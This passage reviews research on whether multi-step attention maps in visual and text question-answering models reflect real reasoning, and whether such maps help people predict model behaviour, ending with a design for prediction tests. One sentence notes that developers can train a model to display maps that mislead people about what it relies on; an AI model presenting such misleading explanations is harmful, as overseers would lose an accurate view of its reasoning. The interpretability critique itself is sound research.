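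Kim and Lee's alternative, DAFT (Dynamics of Attention for Focus Transition), links the rows. Every word starts with a score of 0, so attention starts out even. A trained function f then sets how fast each score changes, given the question, the current scores and the time. The scores at the next step are the old scores plus the accumulated change:

s(t+1) = s(t) + ∫ f(s(τ), τ) dτ, with τ running from t to t+1

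Scores can therefore change only continuously, although the softmax can still turn a small change in scores into a large change in weights.

To measure movement, Kim and Lee add up the Jensen–Shannon divergences between successive rows and call the sum the total length of transition:

TLT = Σₜ JSD(a(t), a(t+1))

The logarithms are to base 2, so each term lies between 0 and 1, and the sum for a network with T steps is at most T − 1. In the earlier example with "film", "not" and "good", the move from step 1 to step 2 has a length of 0.42.

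| | MAC | MAC with DAFT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with four steps | 98.6 ± 0.2% | 98.9 ± 0.2% |
| TLT with four steps (maximum 3) | 2.06 ± 0.15 | 1.62 ± 0.06 |
| TLT as the number of steps grows | Increases | Stays about the same |
| Order in five 12-step copies, for the question about blocks and cubes | Varies greatly | "Shiny cubes" first, then "more green blocks" |

On another, much longer question, five DAFT networks with two to six steps also attended to words in the same order, although each started from a different random initialization.

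The lower TLT is solid evidence that attention moves less, because it covers all 150,000 validation questions, but it isn't evidence about the order of the attended words. Attention that moves from A to B, back to A and to B again has the same TLT as attention that moves from A to B to C to D. Two copies of the model that go through a question in opposite directions can also have identical totals. The evidence about order comes from the printed maps of a few questions.

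Order is easy to measure over a whole test set, though. One way is to compute the mean step at which each word receives its weight:

m(i) = Σₜ t · a(t,i) / Σₜ a(t,i)

If "shiny" has weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 over three steps, its mean step is 1.5. If "green" has 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, its mean step is 2.5. Ranking the words by mean step gives the order for one copy, and Kendall's τ measures how well the rankings from two copies agree. Words that get little weight at every step are best left out, because their ranking is mostly noise.

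Even a perfectly stable order could come from the constraint rather than the task. All DAFT networks start from even attention and have to change it gradually, which excludes many orders. The function f, like MAC's control unit, also never receives the picture. Kim and Lee introduce their method with the question "What color is the cube nearest to the cylinder?", asked about a picture in which all the cubes are brown. That question can be answered without finding the nearest cube, but DAFT can't adjust its word attention for that picture alone.

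Kim and Lee also tried two simpler ways to reduce movement. When they added each step's scores to the previous ones, accuracy fell significantly and all the movement shifted to the last few steps. This shift came from the change in design, though a reader of the maps might have concluded that the network postponed its reasoning. The second method, penalising TLT directly during training, lowered accuracy at every strength they tested.

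### Where people look and where models attend

Knowing what each step should involve helps us judge whether an order is right. In *Attention in Reasoning*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) used GQA, a collection of photographs with automatically generated questions. Each question comes with a list of operations, from which they worked out the relevant objects at every step. To answer one question, whether a bag is to the left of the girl in jeans, a person would look for the jeans, then the girl, then the bag.

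The score for a step is the average attention inside the box around the relevant object, after the picture's attention map has been rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A score of 2 means that attention in the box averages two standard deviations above the mean for the whole picture.

They first applied the score to people. Twenty participants wore a headset with an eye tracker, read a question, saw the picture for three seconds and answered. In the first second, their gaze stayed near the centre and matched the relevant objects poorly. In the next second, it went especially to the objects relevant to the early reasoning steps. In the last second, the gaze of people who answered correctly moved on to the later objects, while the gaze of those who answered wrongly became less accurate.

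None of the three models with several attention maps followed this order. In a network with stacked attention, the first map already matched the objects of the fourth step, and the other maps added little. In MAC and in a model with several heads, all the maps matched the objects of the third or fourth step best and largely missed the earlier ones. In *AiR*, the first version of this work, Chen, Jiang and colleagues found that the maps of two more models, which produce only one map each, also matched the objects of later steps better than those of earlier steps.

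Hudson and Manning's example of MAC's attention moving from ball to cylinder to cylinder therefore doesn't carry over to these photographs. The questions may be part of the reason, since Kim and Lee found that two steps were roughly enough for GQA and that attention moved far less on GQA than on CLEVR.

The comparison with people is also limited because human eyes see sharply only in a small area, so people have to look at the girl and the bag one after the other. A network receives vectors for all the objects at once, and Chen and colleagues note that it can pick up an object's features without attending to it strongly. A map that starts with the bag therefore doesn't prove that the model skipped the girl, and it can't serve as a record of the model's reasoning steps.

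They then trained models to attend to the objects in the annotated order and to predict the operation at each step. This training raised the accuracy of one model, UpDown, from 51.31% to 53.46%, and the models' maps followed the annotated steps better. Most of the gain didn't require a sequence, however. UpDown reached 52.84% when they trained it on the same information with a single map that combined the objects of all the steps.

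The design suggests why the sequence added so little. The new UpDown averages the maps of all T steps and uses only the average to answer:

a(i) = (1/T) Σₜ a(t,i)

The maps resemble a line of reasoning because training required them to. The operation predicted at one step does influence where attention goes at the next. But the network then averages over the steps, so the part that answers the question never receives the order of the maps, and reversing them would leave the answer unchanged.

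The original UpDown's accuracy depends on where its attention goes. Random maps lowered its accuracy by 7.39%, and maps that highlight the annotated objects raised it by 8.00%. But models also gave correct answers with attention on the wrong objects. In one case, the model could rely on paper bowls being uncommon in the data. In another, it attended to the wrong boys, who happened not to be wearing glasses either.

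### Attention that follows sub-questions

Stronger evidence for a meaningful order comes from text. *Self-Assembling Modular Networks for Interpretable Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Jiang and Bansal, 2019) uses HotpotQA, a collection of questions meant to require facts from two documents. One question is which government position was held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The first document identifies her as Shirley Temple, and the second gives the position. She is the bridge entity, the link between the two documents.

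At each step, a controller spreads attention over the question words, and their weighted average is the current sub-question. The controller then mixes the outputs of four modules. Find searches the documents, Relocate searches them again using the previous result, Compare compares two results, and NoOp does nothing. Each sub-question also feeds into the controller's next query, so attention at one step can depend on the previous sub-question, unlike in MAC's official code.

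Jiang and Bansal give three analyses to support their claim that the model's reasoning is readable. They printed question maps for four examples drawn at random from the first ten in their development set. In the Corliss Archer question, the model attends to the phrase about the actress before the phrase about the position, the reverse of their order in the text. Random selection makes it less likely that the examples were chosen to favor the model, but four maps are too few to show how often the order is right.

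The second analysis covers the whole development set. It takes the module with the highest probability at each step and compares the resulting sequence with one that experts would choose. The sequences matched in up to 99.9% of bridge questions and in 68.6% of comparison questions with a yes or no answer.

The 99.9% is less impressive than it sounds, because the expert sequence for every bridge question is Find followed by Relocate, and a controller that always chose these two modules would score 100% on bridge questions. The result for comparison questions shows that the controller does tell the types apart, and with BERT word vectors it matched a stricter standard in 96.9% of these questions. But choosing the right modules only requires recognising the type of question, so it doesn't show that the attention picked the right sub-question. The third analysis looks at the results of the intermediate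 steps, such as the name Shirley Temple, but only in examples.

Extra supervision also helped to produce the order. The training data have no labels for which part of a question belongs to which step, so Jiang and Bansal trained the first Find module to locate the bridge entity, which they identified as the title of one supporting document that also appears in the other. The module can locate Shirley Temple only if the controller passes it the phrase about the actress, so this training leads the controller to attend to that phrase in step 1. Without this supervision, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 49.6% to 45.9%.

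The order of the sub-questions is therefore partly something the developers taught the network, which makes it less surprising but no less useful. They told the controller what the first search should find, but not which words to attend to. To find out what the network would do on its own, someone would have to compare the question maps with and without this supervision, because the drop in accuracy can't replace that comparison.

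### Questions that need fewer steps than they seem to

A question with two parts doesn't always need two steps. If only one of the documents mentions a government position, a model can answer without finding out who played Corliss Archer. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) describes this kind of shortcut in HotpotQA questions that ask for a specific type of thing when few candidates fit. Another shortcut is possible when the facts needed for the answer are redundant.

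A single-step model based on BERT reached an F-score of 67 on HotpotQA, comparable to the best multi-step models of the time. People could also answer more than 80% of the questions without seeing all the paragraphs that the intended reasoning requires. A high score on HotpotQA is therefore little evidence that a network combined two facts. Even when the attention map for a question shows two clear steps, the answer may have needed only one.

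Jiang and Bansal tested their modular network on a version of the data with added documents designed to block such shortcuts. The network's share of exactly correct answers fell from 50.1% to 44.7%, while a single-step baseline's fell from 43.1% to 34.0%. The modular network seems to have depended on shortcuts less than the baseline did, but not to have avoided them entirely. After training on the harder version, however, the baseline scored 44.7% on it, more than it had scored on the ordinary questions. Either the added documents leave other clues, or the baseline can combine facts without visible steps.

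The modular network also gained little from its steps once both models had better word vectors. With BERT, it had an F-score of 71.3, against 70.7 for BERT alone. This shows that the steps on the map aren't necessary for that level of accuracy. It doesn't show that one step of reasoning is enough, because BERT has many layers and may well combine the two facts inside them.

CLEVR also has easier and harder questions, and here the maps do reflect the difference. When Kim and Lee reduced the number of steps from four to two, accuracy on questions about a single attribute, such as an object's colour, fell from 99.6% to 99.3% for DAFT and from 99.6% to 97.5% for MAC. Accuracy fell significantly more on other types of question. In both networks, the single-attribute questions also had the lowest TLT and the comparisons had the highest.

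This is the best evidence in their study that the movement of attention is related to what the task requires. But comparisons also name more objects, so attention may move more simply because it has more phrases to move between. Before interpreting a six-step map, a user can easily check whether the task needs several steps by training the same network with one or two, or by hiding one of the facts that the question supposedly needs. If accuracy barely changes, the task can't support a claim about six steps of reasoning.

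### Maps that narrow down on a diagnosis

In a medical paper, *Step-CoT*, Fan, Ou and colleagues (2026) explicitly infer reasoning from the order of attention. They built a data set of 10,068 chest X-rays, each with seven questions that go from whether there is any abnormality, through its distribution, pattern and location, to the diagnosis. In the printed example, the attention maps start broad and end concentrated on the affected area. They call this "direct, interpretable evidence" of multi-step reasoning.

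The assumption of one operation per step is safe here because the developers gave each step a fixed question, its own classifier and its own training labels. But this design also explains the order of the maps. Deciding whether an X-ray shows anything unusual requires considering the whole picture, while locating the problem requires pointing to a place. Seven separate networks, each trained on one of the questions, might produce the same sequence of broad and narrow maps without any reasoning from one step to the next.

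The maps may also not show where the model attended. In the equations for their main model, the image encoder turns the X-ray into a single vector, and the classifier at each step combines this vector with information from the questions and a memory. The encoder receives only the image, so any attention weights inside it would be identical at all seven steps. Maps that change from step to step must come from another calculation, such as a gradient for each answer. Such maps don't record attention moving, though they may still show which regions affect an answer.

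The memory could provide the missing dependence between steps, because the model writes each prediction into it before the next question. Fan and colleagues removed the memory to test how much it mattered.

| Version | Detecting an abnormality (step 1) | Diagnosis (step 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 91.8% | 78.3% |
| Without memory | 73.7% | 65.5% |

They conclude that the model needs the memory to carry information forward. But accuracy also fell by 18 percentage points at step 1, which has no earlier answer to draw on, so lost information from previous steps can't explain that drop. The version without memory was also worse at diagnosis than a program that always answered "normal", which would be right 67.1% of the time because 1,019 of the 1,518 X-rays in the test set are normal. Both results suggest that removing the memory damaged the network more generally.

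Normal X-rays are also a poor test of sequential reasoning. They make up two-thirds of the cases, and the data set's rules make questions 2 to 6 "not applicable" for them, so almost no answers can build on earlier ones. A more direct test would use abnormal X-rays and write a false answer into the memory after an early step, for example the wrong lung. If the later answers changed to fit the false location, the model would be using its earlier conclusions, but if they stayed the same, it would be answering the questions mostly independently.

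### Recovering a reasoning tree

All of these studies compare maps with an expected order. In *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) did this by trying to predict the correct reasoning for a problem from a model's attention. They represented that reasoning as a tree, with the given facts at the bottom and later inferences above them. Their models, GPT-2 and LLaMA, are ordinary stacks of layers, so a "step" here is a layer and not a repetition.

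Hou and colleagues recorded the attention of the last token in each layer and averaged it over the heads. They then trained a probe on these averages to predict which statements belong to the tree and at what height. For the probe they chose a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an example by looking up the most similar ones, because a method this simple would not learn to solve the reasoning problem itself.

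As a baseline, they ran the same probe on a model with random parameters. Their score is the share of the possible improvement over this baseline:

score = (F − F_random) / (1 − F_random)

Here F is the probe's F-score. For example, when GPT-2 had to find the second-smallest of 16 numbers, the probe identified the relevant numbers with an F-score of 0.968 after GPT-2 was trained on the task and 0.486 when GPT-2 had random parameters, which gives a score of 0.94. The table shows the scores as percentages.

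| Model and task | Model's accuracy | Finding the relevant items | Finding their height in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, second-smallest number, before training on the task | 0% | 6 | 21 |
| GPT-2, same task, after training | 99.4% | 94 | 98 |
| LLaMA, logic problems with 4 statements | 95.1% | 45 | 93 |
| LLaMA, logic problems with 24 statements | 86.1% | 9 | 80 |
| LLaMA, school science questions | 56.3% | 97 | 62 |

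In GPT-2, the probe could identify the relevant numbers from the early layers, but could identify which of them was the answer only from about layer 10. Hou and colleagues regard this as two steps of reasoning. The early step is more interesting because the answer is itself a number in the list, so late attention to it may mean only that the model is copying it into the output.

The results for LLaMA show that how well a probe can read a model's attention can be a poor guide to whether the model answers correctly. With 24 statements, the model solved 86.1% of the logic problems, although the probe could hardly tell from its attention which statements mattered. On the science questions, the probe identified the relevant statements almost perfectly, yet the model got nearly half of the answers wrong. Averaging over heads may have hidden useful patterns in the logic problems, as Hou and colleagues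 acknowledge in general terms.

The attention weights may also contain information that GPT-2 doesn't use to answer, so a further experiment removed some of its heads. Removing the 10% of heads that focused most strongly on numbers of a particular size caused a large drop in accuracy. Removing 40% of the heads, starting with those most focused on particular positions in the list, made little difference. GPT-2 therefore needs heads that distinguish numbers by size. The experiment doesn't test whether the late layers depend on the early ones as the tree predicts, because that would require intervening on a single step.

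For LLaMA, they compared the probe's scores with accuracy over many random samples of logic problems. Accuracy correlated at 0.71 with the height score but only 0.27 with the relevance score. When the height score was high, changing an irrelevant statement was also less likely to disrupt the model's answer. Both results are consistent with the model answering better when its attention follows the tree, but easier problems could raise both accuracy and the probe's score.

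Hou and colleagues used only logic problems whose trees have at most one level above the given facts. They left out the deeper trees, about 30% of the original data, because a problem can have more than one valid solution. In one of their examples, the given statements are that Erin is cold, that cold people are rough and that rough people are white, and the question is whether Erin is white. A model can first infer that Erin is rough, or it can first combine the two rules into "cold people are white" and then apply that to Erin. The data set lists only one of these solutions. If a model's attention followed the other, the probe would count it as a mismatch, even though the reasoning would be sound.

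## What people learn from looking at the maps

Readers should learn something about the network from a good attention map. One way to check is to ask them to predict what the network will do. Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, ran this test on maps with several steps.

The researchers compared MAC with a network of their own on the CLEVR questions about blocks, balls and cylinders. Their network attends to the question words much as MAC does, but at each step it also picks a module with a named function, such as Find or Compare. One version learned by itself which modules to use, and another learned to imitate "expert layouts", sequences of modules that people specified.

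In the first test, people saw the word and picture attention at each step, along with the final answer, and rated how clearly they could follow the network on a scale from 1 (unclear) to 4 (clear). In the second, they didn't see the answer and had to guess whether the network got it right. Half the answers were right, so blind guessing would score 50%.

| Network | Clarity | Correct guesses | 95% interval | Network's own accuracy |
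|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% | 49.6–63.4% | 98.9% |
| Modular, without expert layouts | 3.33 | 62.5% | 55.8–69.2% | 93.0% |
| Modular, with expert layouts | 3.47 | 54.5% | 47.6–61.4% | 96.5% |

The interval is the range of true scores that fit the result reasonably well. For MAC and for the network with expert layouts, it includes 50%, which is chance, so people may have learned nothing useful from those maps. Only the score for the network without expert layouts is clearly above chance, and the maps that people found clearest did not help them predict.

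Hu and colleagues suspect that the network with expert layouts learned to produce sensible-looking sequences that may not reflect how it solves the problem. The other version had no layouts to imitate, so its sequences may be closer to what it needs to answer. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

The difference between the two modular networks is also uncertain. The width of the intervals implies about 200 guesses per network, which gives the difference of 8 percentage points a margin of error of about 10. The study therefore doesn't establish that expert layouts make maps less useful, but it does show that clarity can rise from 2.46 to 3.47 with no detectable gain in prediction.

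The study had no group that saw only the question and the picture, and such a group might also beat 50%, for example by expecting mistakes on long questions. The three networks also make different mistakes. MAC gets about one question in 90 wrong and the network without expert layouts one in 14, so people may have faced harder cases with one network than with another. The modular displays included module names, which could explain much of their clarity. All the results come from one task with computer-generated pictures.

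### Predicting answers about photographs

Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, included the missing control group. They recruited 280 online workers to predict the behavior of a network that answers questions about photographs. Each worker saw one question, such as "Is it raining?", with 100 pictures, the first 50 for practice and the rest for the test. Some workers guessed whether the network would be right, and others guessed its exact answer.

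| Task | No feedback during practice | Feedback during practice | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the network be right? | 62.7% | 75.8% | 58.3% (always guess "right") |
| What will it answer? | 21.3% | 51.1% | 31.4% (its most common answer to that question) |

Feedback after each practice guess helped workers a lot. They learned, for example, that the network usually answers "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture shows. Attention maps over the picture and the question words made no significant difference, whether workers saw them throughout, only during practice, or only in the test without having had feedback.

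The failures were regular enough to predict. A small network that received the model's probabilities for all 1,000 possible answers correctly predicted whether the model's answer was right in 81% of cases. One worker who had seen explanations commented that the model could look at the right spot and still guess wrong. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the task themselves and found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

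Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020) later got a more favourable result in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*. They divided 90 people into six groups. One group saw no explanations, and the others saw attention maps, displays derived from them, or both. People with explanations were better at predicting whether the network would be right, but the improvement was significant only when the network was wrong. Their predictions didn't get worse when the network was right, so they hadn't simply become more suspicious of it. With only 15 people per group, a few unusually good or bad guessers could affect the result.

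People also rated how helpful each explanation was before they made their prediction. Higher ratings went with better predictions when the network was right and worse predictions when it was wrong. This is what we would expect if a convincing map simply leads people to trust the network's answer. The group that could redraw the attention map and see how the answer changed was more confident than the other groups, but its predictions were less accurate on average.

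Maps may be better for learning a network's general strengths. In *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA*, Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2020) asked people to rank four types of question by how well a network handled them. Everyone saw the network's top five answers and their probabilities, and half the participants also saw attention maps. For a network based on BERT, the correlation between people's final rankings and the true ranking was 0.61 without maps and 0.92 with them. For an older network it was 0.76 without maps and 0.81 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Each group had only ten people. Knowing that a network recognises actions better than it counts also doesn't tell people whether a particular count is right.

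Results from the wider research on maps of pictures are just as mixed. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influenced a network. Most of the studies used maps computed from gradients rather than attention weights. Of the 47 studies that included a comparison without maps, 55% found a benefit, 70% found no effect and 30% found harm. The percentages add up to more than 100% because a study can report different results for different conditions.

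The kind of task explains some of this variation. Müller found the most consistent benefits when people had to detect a bias, such as a network relying on the background. Maps didn't help people understand why a network confuses two similar classes, perhaps because they look almost the same for right and wrong answers. The maps also made people more likely to accept wrong answers.

### Highlighted words

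For text, the evidence that maps help people predict a model's answers is weaker. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) gave 30 online workers 40 film reviews with a classifier's answers. One group saw the words with the most attention highlighted, another saw highlights chosen by LIME, a method that tests the classifier on altered texts, and a third saw random words highlighted. The workers then predicted the classifier's answers for 20 new reviews without highlights. The attention highlights gave no definite advantage.

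The same highlights did help when the students were neural networks. A BERT student trained on 1,000 reviews matched the classifier's answers 91.5% of the time without highlights, 90.6% with random highlights and 93.9% with attention highlights. With 8,000 reviews, attention highlights also improved an LSTM student that had no attention of its own, from 85.1% to 88.3%. Attention highlights therefore contain information a learner can use, though perhaps not after only 40 examples.

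What the students learned is less clear. The classifier was right 93.5% of the time, so a student that gets better at judging film reviews will also match it more often. In a separate experiment with human labels, words marked by people also made a student better at judging reviews, raising its accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5% with 600 reviews. Checking whether students also predict the classifier's mistakes would show whether they learned about the classifier or only about reviews.

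More practice with a model doesn't necessarily make explanations useful. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), people could edit texts and watch the model's predictions and explanations change. They predicted the model's answers on new texts only slightly better than chance, and the explanations didn't help. The same was true even of a linear model, which adds up a fixed score for each word.

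*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) separates two kinds of prediction. In forward simulation, people predict the model's answer to a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the model's answer, then predict what the model will do when the input is changed. None of the five explanation methods in the study clearly improved both kinds of prediction on text. One method that people rated among the best didn't noticeably help them predict the model's answers.

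*User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025) measured only how helpful the maps seemed to five medical experts, who each sorted 200 research articles by type of study. A transformer suggested a label for each article, and the display highlighted words by their attention in the last layer, averaged over heads. On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts rated the helpfulness of the highlighted words at about 3 at best, and that of the model's stated probability at more than 4 on average.

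How the weights were drawn also affected the ratings. For systematic reviews, shading behind the words scored 2.58 and bars under the words scored 1.75, although people can compare the lengths of bars more precisely than shades of colour. Carvallo and colleagues didn't test whether any of the displays helped the experts predict the model's answers or notice its mistakes, so the experts' preference for shading doesn't show that they understood the model better with it.

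### Agreement with the words people mark

Another common test compares a map with human judgements about which words matter, as Gui and colleagues did with their keywords. Bibal and colleagues review several such experiments. Sen and colleagues asked people to mark the important words in texts and found that the attention of a bidirectional recurrent network matched the marks fairly well, especially for words on which people agreed. Vashishth and colleagues asked people whether the three most heavily weighted words in 200 texts were relevant to the model's prediction. The judges agreed strongly, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.8 (1 means perfect agreement). But kappa doesn't measure how often they judged the words relevant, because they can also agree that a word is irrelevant.

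Even a perfect match between a map and the words people mark would show only that the map is plausible, because those people have read the text but have no access to the network.

This matters most when the network is wrong. Tang and colleagues found a flaw in their network because its map gave "dreadful" more weight than "great" for the food. A test of agreement would have given that map a low score. A map with most of its weight on "great" would have scored higher, but it would have hidden the flaw.

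A model can perform well without attending to text the way human readers do. *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) compared the attention of neural networks with the eye movements of 23 people who read film plots and answered questions about them. LSTM and convolutional networks did better when their attention was more like the readers'. This relationship did not hold for XLNet, the transformer that performed best.

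Developers can also train a model to show maps that mislead people about what it relies on.

### How to run a prediction test

The test of a display is whether it improves people's predictions, not whether they like it. Measuring this requires a control group that sees no map. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) points out that some earlier studies of highlighted words had no such group, so nobody knows whether their participants would have done as well without the highlights.

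A basic version of the test has five steps:

1. Before looking at any maps, draw equal numbers of right and wrong answers at random from the test set.
2. Assign people at random to three groups. All of them see the text and the question. One group sees nothing else, another sees the real maps, and the third sees placebo maps, for example maps from other sentences of the same length.
3. Let everyone practise on the same cases, with feedback on what the network answered.
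4. Ask for predictions on new cases without showing the network's answer.
5. Compare the groups separately on cases where the network was right and where it was wrong.

A placebo group trains with uninformative maps, to test whether people do better just because a map makes them pay more attention. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a test with such a group for image classifiers. The placebo group predicted worse than people who had no maps. People who train with real maps should therefore predict better than both groups.

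Right and wrong answers need separate scores because a map can make people more suspicious of answers without making them better judges. Suppose the control group correctly judges 70% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, while the map group correctly judges 50% and 60%. Both groups score 55% overall, but anyone who looked only at the wrong answers would conclude that the map helped.

A final test that shows the maps measures whether they help people judge the case in front of them, while one that hides the maps measures what people have learned about the network in general. Pruthi and colleagues prefer to hide them because a map can reveal the answer without explaining it. For example, if a map highlighted the first word whenever the answer was "negative" and the second whenever it was "positive", people could predict every answer without learning why the network gave it.

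Counterfactual questions are harder to answer from such a code. A study could show people the restaurant sentence, the network's answer and the map, then ask them to predict the network's answer when "slow" replaces "dreadful". A control group would get the same information without the map.

The test also needs enough people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one between 54.5% and 62.5%, each group needs about 590 independent guesses. Guesses by the same person are not fully independent, so the total has to be multiplied by

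1 + (m − 1) · ρ

where m is the number of guesses per person and ρ is the correlation between guesses by the same person. With 20 guesses each and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, and each group needs about 58 people.

If few participants are available, each person can see some cases with maps and others without. *FaCT* (2025), a study of explanations for image classifiers, used this kind of design with 38 participants and showed nobody the same item in both versions. In a prediction test, however, people may apply what they learned from the maps to the cases without them, which would make the maps look less useful than they are.

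For a map with several steps, another group could see the same rows in a random order. If its members predict as well as those who see the true order, the order isn't helping anyone understand the network.
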